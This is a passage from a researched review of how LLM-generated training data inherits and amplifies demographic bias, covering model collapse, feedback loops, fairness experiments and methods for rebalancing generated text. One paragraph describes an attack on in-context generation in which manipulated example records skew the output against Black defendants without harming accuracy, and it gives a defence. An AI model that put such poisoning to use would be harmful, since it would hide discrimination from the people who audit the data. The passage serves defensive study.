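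Some of the labels may also have been wrong. The prompt for the contextual implicit type, as printed in the paper, asks for a biography of a person with a given name and mentions no profession. If the researchers used it in this form, the model might have written about João as a footballer, and the biography might then have been labelled "architect" in the training set. This type of prompt was one of the most harmful, and wrong labels would explain the harm more simply than the subtle influence of names that Li and colleagues propose.

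Every comparison also depends on the same run at γ = 0, because the seven kinds of prompt are the same experiment when there is no generated data. If that run happened to be unusually good for women and bad for men, all 28 results with generated data would seem to show women losing and men gaining. The agreement between prompts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The easiest way to improve the study would be to run the baseline several times.

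Li and colleagues report significance tests, with p-values below 0.00001 for the changes in both men's and women's accuracy. They don't explain what they counted as an observation. If they treated the different prompts and shares as independent, the tests don't account for the shared baseline. They also report a highly significant difference between men and women, but women were ahead before the researchers added any generated data.

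### Evidence from other experiments

*LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) provides evidence that training on generated text can change a model's biases even when the text isn't about social groups. In its experiments, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers to neutral prompts. The students' overall scores on a test of social bias changed by up to 36% of their original value. In one pairing of two Llama 2 models, the score for disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%.

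The students didn't always become more like their teachers. In some cases a student's bias score fell even though its teacher's was higher. So "inheritance" is a poor name for at least some of the effects of training one model on another's text. Auditing the generated data also isn't enough to predict the result, because neutral text may have side effects and biased text may not pass its bias on. Li and colleagues mostly studied models that learn from their own output, so their results may not apply when the student and teacher are different models.

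The closest thing to an independent replication is *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), which uses the same collection of biographies and a small Qwen model. It reports an equal opportunity gap, combined across 28 professions by squaring, of 13.2 points after training on human text and 15.8 to 17.5 points after one round of training on generated text.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

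A better experiment would change one thing at a time. The table describes five comparisons for a training set the size of Li and colleagues'. "Switched" means a program has changed the names, pronouns and other gendered words in a random half of the generated biographies, so that a person's gender is no longer connected to the rest of the text.

| Training data | Compare with | What the difference measures |
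|---|---|---|
| 1,800 real biographies, half of women | 3,600 real, half of women | Losing real text |
| 3,600 real, half of them in the generator's mix of women and men | 3,600 real, half of women | The mix alone |
| 1,800 real and 1,800 generated, switched | 3,600 real, half of women | Mainly generated text as such, including wrong labels |
| 1,800 real and 1,800 generated, half of women | The same biographies, switched | Differences in how the generator writes about women and men |
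| 1,800 real and 1,800 generated, as they come | 1,800 real and 1,800 generated, half of women | The generator's mix |

If accuracy on women's biographies falls as soon as generated text is introduced, even with the genders switched, the main problem is generated text in general. If it falls only when the original genders are restored, the generator is writing about women in a way that makes their professions harder to recognise. De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection is large enough to supply the additional real biographies.

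Ma and colleagues' equations describe part of this design. Let P be the distribution of the real data, and divide people into cells, such as women surgeons. For each cell c, let P_c be the distribution of real biographies and S_c that of generated ones, and let a_c be the number of generated biographies in the cell divided by the number of real biographies in the whole dataset. Adding real and generated biographies in the same proportions gives the two mixtures

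(P + Σ a_c P_c) / (1 + Σ a_c) and (P + Σ a_c S_c) / (1 + Σ a_c).

Comparing a model trained on P with one trained on the mixture of real biographies shows the effect of changing the proportions. Comparing the models trained on the two mixtures shows the harm done by imperfect generation.

The equations also show how this effect should depend on the generated share, which here is γ = Σ a_c / (1 + Σ a_c). If the total variation distance between generated and real biographies is at most ε in every cell, the distance between the two mixtures is at most γε. With ε = 0.4, this bound is 0.02 at a generated share of 5% and 0.2 at 50%. An effect that is as strong at 5% as at 50% is therefore suspicious, although a small change in the data can sometimes change a classifier's behavior sharply. This is why the disagreement between the two versions of Li and colleagues' hiring results matters.

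None of these runs would connect the result to the pre-training corpus. Li and colleagues repeatedly suggest that imbalances there are responsible, but they didn't count the groups in any model's corpus or retrain a model on a different one. To test the connection, researchers would have to retrain generators on altered corpora, have each one write biographies, and train the same classifier separately on each set. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes models, reports that data imbalances and model biases are both well documented, but that studies measuring the connection across the whole process are missing.

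## Training on generated data over several rounds

Most experiments on bias inheritance stop after a model has trained on generated text once. If that model then generates the next training dataset, a distortion too small to matter in one round could grow with each repetition. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, model collapse, in which successive models reproduce the distribution of the original data less and less accurately. The models first lose rare cases, and eventually their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original text.

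### Why rare cases disappear first

Even a perfect generator, one that reproduces the exact proportions in its training data, would lose rare cases, because every dataset is a finite sample. If a group has a share q of the texts, the chance that a sample of M texts contains none about the group is

(1 − q)^M.

If a group appears in one of every 1,000 texts, a random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. For a group that appears in 20% of the texts, the chance is practically zero. Once a group is missing from the data, the next model can't learn about it, so the loss is permanent. After five rounds, the chance that the small group has been lost is about 73%.

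Shumailov and colleagues show that if these rounds continued long enough, only one category would remain, and that each category's chance of being the one left equals its original share. A category with a 20% share would therefore have an 80% chance of disappearing, but this could take thousands of rounds. After five rounds of 1,000 texts, its share would typically have drifted up or down by about three percentage points. Chance alone mostly threatens very small groups, but errors that push in the same direction every round can also shrink larger minorities.

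The researchers' experiment with language models included such an error because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so neglects less likely ones. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that dataset. When prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a random 10% of the original text in every round limited the damage, although those models also made ten passes through their data instead of five.

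Shumailov and colleagues argue that losing rare events is a matter of fairness because these events are often relevant to marginalised groups. They didn't count any groups in the generated text, so their paper doesn't test this argument.

### Repeated sharpening

Sampling at a temperature below 1 is an error that always pushes the same way. Suppose that each text requires one choice between a majority and a minority, that every model learns the shares in its training data exactly, and that the datasets are large enough to ignore chance. Every model generates at T = 0.7, and nobody filters or rebalances the output. Each round then raises the minority's odds (its share divided by the majority's) to the power 1/T. If the original share is p, the odds after n rounds are

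(p / (1 − p))^(1/Tⁿ).

The table follows a minority that starts with 20% of the human text, under four ways of building each new training set. In the last row, the developer keeps all earlier data and adds a generated set as large as the original.

| New training set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | 12.1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% |
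| 10% human, 90% generated | 12.9% | 7.5% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Half human, half generated | 16.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| All earlier data plus generated text | 16.1% | 13.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 0%, very slowly |

Human text stops the decline because each round adds text in which the minority's share is still the original 20%. The minority's share of the mixed data settles at 13.2%, but its share of the generated half is only 6.3%.

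The same process increases a majority's share. If women were 80% of the nurses in the human text, three rounds without any human text would raise their share to 98%. A dataset covering several occupations could therefore lose both its female surgeons and its male nurses while the overall numbers of women and men hardly changed.

Real generators can violate these assumptions, for example by giving most members of a minority the same popular name. The table shows how a fixed distortion compounds. To make a forecast, a developer would have to measure the actual distortion.

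### Keeping the original data

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists two common remedies: keeping all the earlier data, and adding human data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the first. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the previous dataset with generated stories or adding the new stories to it. The models' predictions of held-out original stories got worse with replacement, and did so faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. With accumulation, the predictions stayed as good or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

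Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression, where each new model fits a line to points that the previous model generated with some random noise. If the first model's error is c, the average errors after n rounds are

cn with replacement, and c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) with accumulation.

The second sum never exceeds 1.64c, because each new batch is a smaller fraction of the growing dataset. This limit depends on the noise being random, so that errors from different rounds partly cancel. The effects of sharpening don't cancel, so the minority in the last row of the table keeps shrinking even though the developer discards no data.

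The average error can also stay stable while small groups or unusual details disappear from the data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated images of celebrities' faces, the faces still varied by gender but no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. Similarly, a dataset of generated biographies might still include women surgeons, but none who trained abroad or changed careers.

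Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds much more pessimistic: even if only 1% of the training data is generated, adding more data may eventually stop improving the model. In their simplest case, with a very large dataset, the extra error is approximately

γ²D,

where γ is the generated share and D measures how much the generated data differ from the real data. The error can't fall below this level unless γ shrinks too. But at γ = 0.01 the extra error is 2,500 times smaller than at γ = 0.5, so it could be real and still too small to notice.

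The two papers use "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean an error that more data can't remove. An error can be both bounded and permanent, as with the minority that settles at 13.2%. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) similarly reports that fresh real data slowed the effects of repeated training on logical expressions but didn't cancel them.

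### When feedback stays stable

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) ask what keeps a bias from growing when models label some of the training data for later models. They imagine photographs of women who work in healthcare that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels in the training data are "nurse". A classifier that makes as few errors as possible would label every new photograph "nurse", so the next training set would contain too many "nurse" labels. A model that chose "nurse" at random for two thirds of the photographs would make more errors but preserve the proportions.

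Their theory rests on a quantity δ, the largest difference between a bias in the training data and the same bias in the model's output. If a fraction γ of each round's new data comes from the model, only that fraction of the previous round's distortion carries over. The total distortion is therefore at most

δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ).

The limit is 2δ when half the new data comes from humans and 5δ when one fifth does. In the half-human row of the table above, sharpening shifts a share by at most about 7.9 percentage points in one round, so the limit is about 15.8 points. The share in the generated text actually falls by 13.7 points, from 20% to 6.3%.

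Bias can be severe even if it has a finite limit. Taori and Hashimoto trained models to describe photographs of activities such as cooking, and looked at categories in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when models supplied half of the new labels and 97% when they supplied 80%. Most of the distortion appeared before models trained on any generated labels. In categories with mostly men, the models' labels shifted towards men.

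The researchers also had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, complete sentences over 13 rounds, with 80% of each round's new text written by the model. They measured repetitiveness by counting quotation marks. With a sampling method that keeps most of the model's range of possible words, the average number per text rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theory predicted. They estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the limit too low.

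Bias doesn't always grow in the harmful direction. With beam search, the share of toxic completions fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% among human-written completions. The theory describes how faithfully models preserve a property of their data, and a model faithful to a biased corpus would preserve its bias.

### The "fairness collapse" experiments

Proskurina and colleagues tested repeated training on biographies in August 2026. They took 27,752 human-written biographies from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, with the same number for each of 28 professions but unequal numbers for women and men. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on these biographies, then ran five rounds of training on generated text under four regimes.

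The regimes combine two ways of generating text with two ways of training. In "seeded" generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so it wrote only about half of each text. In "few-shot" generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones from the same profession. In "recursive" training, each round continued training the previous model. In "iterative" training, the previous model generated the text, but training restarted from an earlier version of the model. As a control, the researchers repeatedly trained the model on the human biographies alone.

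In the test, each model was given a real biography and chose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, combined across professions by squaring. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human text.

| Regime | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, seeded | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
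| Recursive, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Iterative, seeded | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Human text only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – |

All 20 results with generated text are higher than the starting point, and the control stays between 11 and 13 after round 0. This is good evidence that the generated biographies, and not just the extra training, widened the gap. Li and colleagues' five-round experiment had no such control.

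There is less evidence that the gap keeps growing. Averaged across the four regimes, it was 16.5 points after the first round and 17.4 after the fifth, so most of the increase came in the first round. In the recursive few-shot regime, the gap nearly returned to its starting point, but this probably wasn't a recovery, because the model's accuracy had fallen from 80.1% to 71.7% and a classifier that does badly for everyone can have a small gap.

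Because the combined score squares each gap, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of its increase in the recursive seeded regime. The gap for attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in men's favour, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in women's favour. The model had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals and nurses from physicians, so it was increasingly likely to mistake female attorneys for paralegals and male nurses for physicians. For surgeons, whom the model had to distinguish from dentists, the gap was smaller after five rounds than at the start in all four regimes.

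Some of the other results look like noise. In the iterative seeded regime, the gap for fashion models went from 46.0 points in men's favour to 11.9 in women's favour in a single round, and ended at 34.8 in men's favour. Proskurina and colleagues ran each regime only once, so it is unclear how much of any change would reappear in a second run. After round 1, the two few-shot regimes also have almost identical gaps in every profession, which suggests they share much of that first round and so aren't fully independent.

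### Does bias appear before collapse?

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they propose using this deterioration as an early warning. Two of their comparisons support this conclusion. After the first round of seeded generation, the gap had risen by 2.7 points in the recursive regime and 4.3 points in the iterative one, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had barely changed from 42.1% in either regime.

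But the initial training on human-written biographies had raised the gap by a similar amount, from 10.3 points in the original Qwen model to 13.2. An increase of two or three points in one round therefore doesn't show a problem specific to generated data.

Their evidence from perplexity is weak. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 16 means that it is as uncertain as if choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In the recursive seeded regime, perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 while the gap grew, but the researchers measured it on the text that each model had just trained on. Generated text is often easier to predict than human text, so the score could improve even if the model were getting worse at predicting real biographies. Measuring perplexity on a fixed set of human biographies that the models had never seen would have tested this.

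The later decline in general knowledge isn't specific to generated data either. The MMLU score was 33.8% after round 4 in the recursive seeded regime, and 34.6% after the same amount of training in the control. Repeatedly training a small model on a narrow set of biographies seems to make it forget other subjects, whether or not the biographies were generated. But the score fell much further in the recursive few-shot regime, to 26.9% after round 4 and 24.6% after round 5, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

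The other measures of bias are also hard to interpret. On average, the models predicted men's biographies less well than women's. This difference grew in the recursive regimes, but almost as much in the control. On a test of whether the model prefers stereotyped sentences to similar ones without the stereotype, the recursive seeded model became slightly less biased, going from 57.8% to 55.6%. Another bias score doubled in the same regime, but the researchers don't report it for the control.

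The study is therefore evidence that one round of training on generated biographies can widen the gap between women and men while general knowledge stays about the same, but it doesn't establish that bias normally precedes collapse. A better test would use a larger model, run each regime several times and take the same measurements for the control.

### When each model looks fine beside the last

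The mix of groups in generated data and the quality of that data can deteriorate separately. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on the previous one's output, and used classifiers to identify the groups in the images. With a dataset of celebrities' faces, the minority group's share of the images fell to 0% within ten generations. With a dataset chosen for its balance of race and gender, the images became useless for training while the mix of groups stayed about the same, so counting groups would not have revealed the problem.

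It was also hard to predict which group would become dominant. In one experiment with coloured digits, the images converged on a shape resembling an 8, and the category that included 8 became dominant. The classifiers assigned a group even to badly degraded images, so the group shares in late generations may partly reflect how the classifiers label such images. These experiments involved only images, and language models could fail differently.

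Wyllie and colleagues warn that how fair a model seems depends on which labels it is compared with. In another experiment with digits, they trained each classifier on labels supplied by its predecessor. Over 40 generations, accuracy on the original data fell by 10 to 15 percentage points and the differences between groups grew. Yet each classifier agreed almost perfectly with its predecessor's labels and seemed perfectly fair when measured against them. Mixing in real data greatly slowed the decline.

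### What to monitor in each round

A developer should compare every round with the original human data and the first model, as well as with the previous round. If a minority's share falls by 5% of its value each round, it goes from 20% to 19%, then to 18.05%. Each step might look like ordinary variation, but after ten rounds the share would be about 12%.

An auditor should count people from each group in the generated text separately from the mixture, and in each occupation separately from the total. If the auditor finds nobody from a group in 300 randomly chosen texts, the group's share is probably below 1%, but it could be 0.5% or zero. The auditor should also track a few uncommon details, such as training abroad or a late change of career, because these can disappear while the group's share stays the same.

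Each model should then classify the same human-written biographies, which must never enter the training data. The developer needs to know the accuracy for women and men in every profession, as well as the combined gap. Calculating perplexity separately on the women's and men's biographies would show whether the model is getting worse at predicting real text about either group.

Tests over several rounds need repeated runs and a control trained only on human text, just as single-round tests do. If these are too expensive for every round, the first round is the best place for them, because much of the damage appeared at the start in both Taori and Hashimoto's experiments and those of Proskurina and colleagues.

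The developer should also record which texts a model wrote, and which model wrote them. Without these records, the developer can't calculate the generated share γ, and could count generated biographies as human-written in the next round. With them, the developer can roughly forecast how far the distortion could grow. If the generated text differs from the model's training data by 3 percentage points after one round, Taori and Hashimoto's formula gives a limit of about 6 points when humans wrote half the new data, and 30 points when they wrote a tenth. If later measurements exceed that limit, the distortion in each round is larger than first estimated, and the developer should find out why before generating more text.

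## Correcting the imbalance when generating

A developer who finds an imbalance in generated data can try to prevent it in the next batch by controlling whom the generator writes about and what material it starts from. Either way, the developer must first decide how much text each group should have.

### Choosing a target

Suppose a developer has 10,000 real biographies, 500 of them about members of a minority. The minority makes up 10% of the population, and a classifier needs about 1,500 biographies of minority members to recognise their occupations reliably. The table compares three targets, assuming the developer generates biographies only of minority members.

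| Target | Biographies to add | Minority's share of the data | Generated part of the minority's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 556 | 10% | 53% |
| Enough examples to learn from | 1,000 | 13.6% | 67% |
| Equal shares | 9,000 | 50% | 95% |

Generating groups in proportion to their share of the population suits data meant to represent that population, such as simulated survey respondents. It also helps when a classifier's probabilities have to match real frequencies. If women are half of the surgeons in the training data but 15% of the surgeons in the data the classifier is used on, it may overestimate the probability that a woman is a surgeon and underestimate it for a man. But a group that makes up 0.5% of the population gets only 50 of every 10,000 biographies, even if training the classifier requires more.

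Equal shares give mistakes about each group the same weight in training. If the shares are equal within every occupation, they also stop the classifier from treating wording typical of women as evidence against "surgeon". But a model then writes 95% of the minority's biographies and none of the majority's, so the classifier could learn to associate the generator's style with the minority, or with whichever occupations the generated biographies describe. Generating some of the majority's biographies too would reduce this risk.

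To find how many examples are enough, the developer can train the classifier on 100, 200, then 400 real biographies of the group, and stop when doubling the number barely improves the results. Generated biographies usually improve a classifier less than real ones, so this number is the minimum to generate. It is often the most sensible target for training a classifier, because it is based on how well the classifier works for the group and requires less generated text than giving every group an equal share.

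The developer also has to allow for the imbalance in the real data. If n real texts have a share s about a group, and the developer adds m generated texts to reach an overall share t, the group's share of the generated texts must be

g = t + (n/m)(t − s).

If a dataset has 1,000 real biographies of surgeons, 14.6% of them about women, adding 1,000 generated ones split evenly by gender raises women's share to only 32.3%. To reach 50%, 85.4% of the generated biographies must be about women. With fewer than 708 generated biographies, the required share would exceed 100%, so the developer needs to generate at least that many.

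### Drawing attributes before the model writes

Telling the generator the target proportions, for example by asking it to make the surgeon a woman half of the time, can fail badly when each biography comes from a separate request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate requests, it chose the first option every time. When they reversed the percentages, it always chose the second.

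Post-training makes this problem worse. For five such targets, the average total variation distance between the requested shares and those the OLMo 2 base model produced was 0.24. It rose after each stage of post-training and ended at 0.44. The developer should therefore leave the random choices to an ordinary program and give the model only the outcome:

1. List the attributes that matter, with the target share of each combination.
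2. Have the program draw one combination for each text.
3. Insert it into the prompt, for example "a 52-year-old woman who is a surgeon in Leeds".
4. Have the model write the text.
5. Check that the text matches the attributes, and count the groups again.

Drawing every attribute separately would produce impossible people, such as a 24-year-old chief surgeon. The program can avoid this by drawing the attributes in order, so that each depends on the earlier ones:

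P(age, sex, place) × P(education | age, sex, place) × P(job | education, age, sex).

NVIDIA used this approach for Nemotron-Personas, the collection that includes the Korean dataset Song and Hong audited. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company made the American version, which has a million records covering more than 560 occupations and about 29,000 postal areas. A program draws each person from a statistical model of selected relationships between attributes, based on Census Bureau tables and data on how common names are. It then adds personality traits from a separate source. One request to a language model turns the result into a structured profile, and a second produces descriptions of the person in different contexts. When NVIDIA's researchers tried using a language model alone, it failed to reproduce the age distribution or relationships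 such as how education varies by place and sex.

The method preserves only the relationships that its makers include in the statistical model. If the model makes a person's job depend on education but not on sex, women and men with the same education will be equally likely to be surgeons. That would be a mistake in a simulated population, but may be what a developer wants in training data.

Random draws vary by chance, so 100 surgeons drawn at 50% could include only 40 women. Setting a fixed number for each combination avoids this. The program can also vary other details, such as the surgeon's speciality, type of hospital and career stage. If it draws them from the same lists for women and men, the model can't give all the women the same speciality. Greco and colleagues recommend supplying concrete conditions like these instead of asking a model to "be diverse".

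They also warn that quality checks, like the filters applied to a pre-training corpus, can unbalance a balanced dataset by removing rare cases or text in dialect. Generating more biographies of the affected group restores their number, but the replacements will all be of the kind that the check accepts.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

GPT-4o could describe the requested mixtures, even though it couldn't produce them one answer at a time. When Jang and colleagues asked for a whole distribution in a single request, the average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for separate answers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had already proposed verbalized sampling, a method that uses this ability. The method is to prompt the model for several answers and an estimated probability for each, in a format that a program can read; *Gacha Decoding* (2026) gives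 an example. A program then draws one answer according to the stated probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

Verbalized sampling may help mostly because the model writes its answers together and can avoid repeating itself, while asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with asking a model for all the answers it can think of. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, asking for probabilities raised a small Llama model's coverage of the possible answers from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

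The stated probabilities can also be biased. If the model lists four men and one woman as candidate surgeons and gives the woman a probability of 15%, sampling from these probabilities would reproduce the imbalance. The developer can keep the five candidates but assign new probabilities, 50% for the woman and 12.5% for each man. But the same woman would then appear in half of the biographies, so it is better to ask for several men and several women.

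Verbalized sampling may be more useful for opinions, which official statistics rarely cover. When GPT-4o described how the public would answer 100 questions from American surveys, its distributions were an average distance of 0.22 from the real ones. When it answered as 100 different people instead, the distance was 0.46. A developer could first ask for the distribution of opinions, then request essays expressing each opinion in those proportions. Even so, about 22 of every 100 essays would have to express a different opinion for the set to match the population.

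### Starting from text by members of the group

Drawn attributes determine who appears in a text, but not how the person speaks or what they care about. The developer can supply some of this by collecting texts written by members of the group, putting a few into each prompt, and asking for a new text on another subject, changing the examples regularly. Sandoval and colleagues included such examples in their prompts when the models wrote African American Language that many participants found authentic. But a thousand texts generated from 20 people's writing still draw on the experience of only those 20 people.

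A model may also copy its examples too closely. Subah (2024) tested this in her University of Cambridge master's thesis, *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness in Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Tabular Data*. She used COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants that records whether each was found to have reoffended within two years. She gave GPT-4o mini 40 real records and had it generate 1,000 new ones. The new records covered about 4% of the variety in the real data when the prompt contained only the examples, and 88% when it also explained the task and asked for diverse records.

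An imbalance in the prompt's examples can also carry over to the output. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured this in four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They put 20 to 100 example records in each prompt and generated 5,000 records per setting. In one experiment, they varied the fraction of Black people in example census records without changing how they chose the other attributes. In all four models, the fraction of Black people in the output rose roughly linearly with the fraction in the prompt. The output followed the examples more closely when the prompt contained more of them.

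They describe the output as a blend of what the model would write without a skewed prompt and what the examples show. In simplified form, a group's share of the output is

(1 − α) × default share + α × share in the examples,

where α grows with the number of examples. If the default share is 10%, the examples have 40% and α is 0.8, the output will have 34%. A developer who wants 40% would need examples with 47.5%. The researchers offer the blend as a way of thinking about the problem and didn't estimate α, so a developer would have to measure it in a small trial.

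Balancing the number of examples from each group isn't enough, because the model also copies what the examples show about each group. In another experiment, Recasens and colleagues told the models to write equal numbers of records for women and men. In the examples, they varied the percentage of women who had high incomes and kept the percentage for men at 50%. As the percentage rose for women in the examples, it also rose for women in the generated records. A model could even learn a pattern that counting incomes by gender or by race alone would miss, such as high incomes for Black women and White men but low incomes for White women and Black men.

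Someone who contributes examples to a shared collection could exploit this. The researchers simulated this on COMPAS by inserting records of Black defendants who had reoffended. When they manipulated 30% of the 80 examples, the difference between Black and other defendants' outcomes in one model's data grew from 13 to 25 percentage points. When a classifier was trained on another model's data, the difference in its predictions for real people grew from 5 to 27 points. The classifier's macro-F1 score fell only from 0.52 to 0.49, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the attack.

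Their best defence removes examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal brings the groups' rates of the outcome closest together, until the rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. This generally reduced the difference in the classifier's predictions between groups. In one case, however, the equal opportunity gap rose from 9 points to 36 even though the difference in how often the classifier predicted high incomes fell from 12 points to 1. A developer who needs a small equal opportunity gap therefore has to measure it directly.

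### Telling the model to be fair

Writing instructions takes less effort than getting new examples. Subah tested six fairness instructions with GPT-4o mini, each with 40 COMPAS examples. The table shows the difference between Black and White defendants' reoffending rates in the generated records, and the accuracy of a decision tree (a simple classifier) trained on those records.

| Instruction | Difference in the data (points) | Accuracy |
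|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 60.8% |
| Equal rates of reoffending | 14.1 | 52.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 7.9 | 54.1% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 7.2 | 54.4% |
| Same outcome for similar people | 7.2 | 55.2% |
| Outcomes independent of race | 3.7 | 54.1% |
| General request for fairness | 3.2 | 51.7% |

The difference in the real data was 13.5 points. Oddly, the only instruction that failed to reduce it was the one to make the rates equal, which is what the measure checks. Two of the successful instructions concern the error rates of a classifier, although writing the records involves no classifier. The model may therefore have responded to the general idea of racial fairness more than to the definitions. The results varied greatly between the five runs for each instruction, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

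The loss of accuracy is serious. About 53% of the people in COMPAS did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody would reoffend is more accurate than the classifier from the general fairness prompt. Some loss is unavoidable when the real outcomes differ between groups and the generated ones don't, and it may be acceptable if the real outcomes partly reflect unequal policing. Better classifiers lost less accuracy. With logistic regression, telling the language model to make outcomes independent of race lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 61.3% and the difference in predictions from 30 points to 19.

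Subah balanced the examples by race and outcome for the fairness prompts but chose them at random for the comparison in the table. With balanced examples and no fairness instruction, the difference in the data was 13.0 points, so the instructions seem responsible for the smaller differences. She doesn't report accuracy for that combination, so the balanced examples could explain part of the loss in accuracy.

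### Swapping group terms

Another method copies existing examples and changes only the group the person belongs to. In a male surgeon's biography, for example, a program replaces "he" with "she" and "Daniel" with "Grace", keeps the label "surgeon", and adds the new version to the dataset. The new biography includes a real surgeon's training and operations, which the generator might have left out when writing about a woman. But it still describes a man's career, so it lacks anything that distinguishes women surgeons' careers.

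Mechanical replacement also produces strange sentences. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation*, Karri, Mallireddy and colleagues give the examples of a pregnant patient who becomes "he" and a woman who "mans the grill". To avoid this, they had GPT-4 rewrite each sentence for the other gender while preserving its meaning and label. Automated checks rejected rewrites that lost the label or contained toxic language, and people reviewed about 5% of those that passed. The table compares classifiers trained on the original sentences alone, the originals plus swapped copies, and the originals plus GPT-4's rewrites.

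| Training data | Overall accuracy | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 points |
| With swapped copies | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 0.7 points |
| With GPT-4 rewrites | 99.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 1.9 points |

Swapping nearly closed the gap but slightly lowered accuracy, while the rewrites gave the highest accuracy and left a small gap in women's favour. These results are weak evidence about harder tasks, because the classifier only had to decide whether a sentence mentions "cash", which a word search would always get right for both genders. The prompt also told GPT-4 to keep the word, so the rewrites were unlikely to make the label wrong. In a real biography, changing the details that suggest a person's gender might also remove evidence of their profession.

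The paper is also unclear about when the researchers set aside the test sentences. It says in one place that they separated the training and test sentences before adding anything, and in another that they split "the datasets", including the augmented one, into 70% for training and 30% for testing. If they split the data after adding sentences, some test sentences could have been near copies of training sentences, which would raise the scores. GPT-4 also wrote two versions of each sentence, so the classifier may have improved simply because it had more examples. A fair comparison would add the same number of sentences for each method and test every classifier on the same human-written sentences.

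### Generated examples for small groups

*On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026), a study from ETS, an American testing organisation, gives a more realistic test. The researchers trained a model to score school essays from 1 to 6. White pupils wrote 46.6% of the 10,875 training essays and Asian pupils only 4.2%. To generate more essays, the researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays with the same score, all from pupils of one racial or ethnic group. They told each model to guess the group from five options and then write new essays in the same style.

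The guesses matched the group in the source for about a third of the essays, while random guessing would have matched a fifth. GPT-4 most often guessed "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", whichever group had written the examples. The essays may contain few clues to the writer's group. A classifier that the researchers trained to recognise the group was right only 52.5% of the time, while always answering "White" would have been right about 44% of the time.

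They then added the generated essays for every group except White pupils, with separate training sets for correct and incorrect guesses. The table shows the scoring model's agreement with human scorers (1 is perfect). It also shows how far the model's average score was above the human average, in standard deviations, for the groups with the lowest and highest excess.

| Essays added | Number | Agreement | Excess, lowest to highest group |
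|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| GPT-4, correct guess | 1,249 | 0.826 | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| GPT-4, incorrect guess | 2,764 | 0.829 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, correct guess | 1,182 | 0.825 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, incorrect guess | 3,035 | 0.833 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

In Badola and colleagues' study, the generated essays mostly corrected a tendency to score everyone too generously. Scores became more accurate on average for every group, including White pupils, for whom the researchers added no essays. The researchers conclude that the generated essays reduced bias even though the models guessed the groups poorly, but the difference between the groups didn't shrink. It was 0.03 before augmentation and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards.

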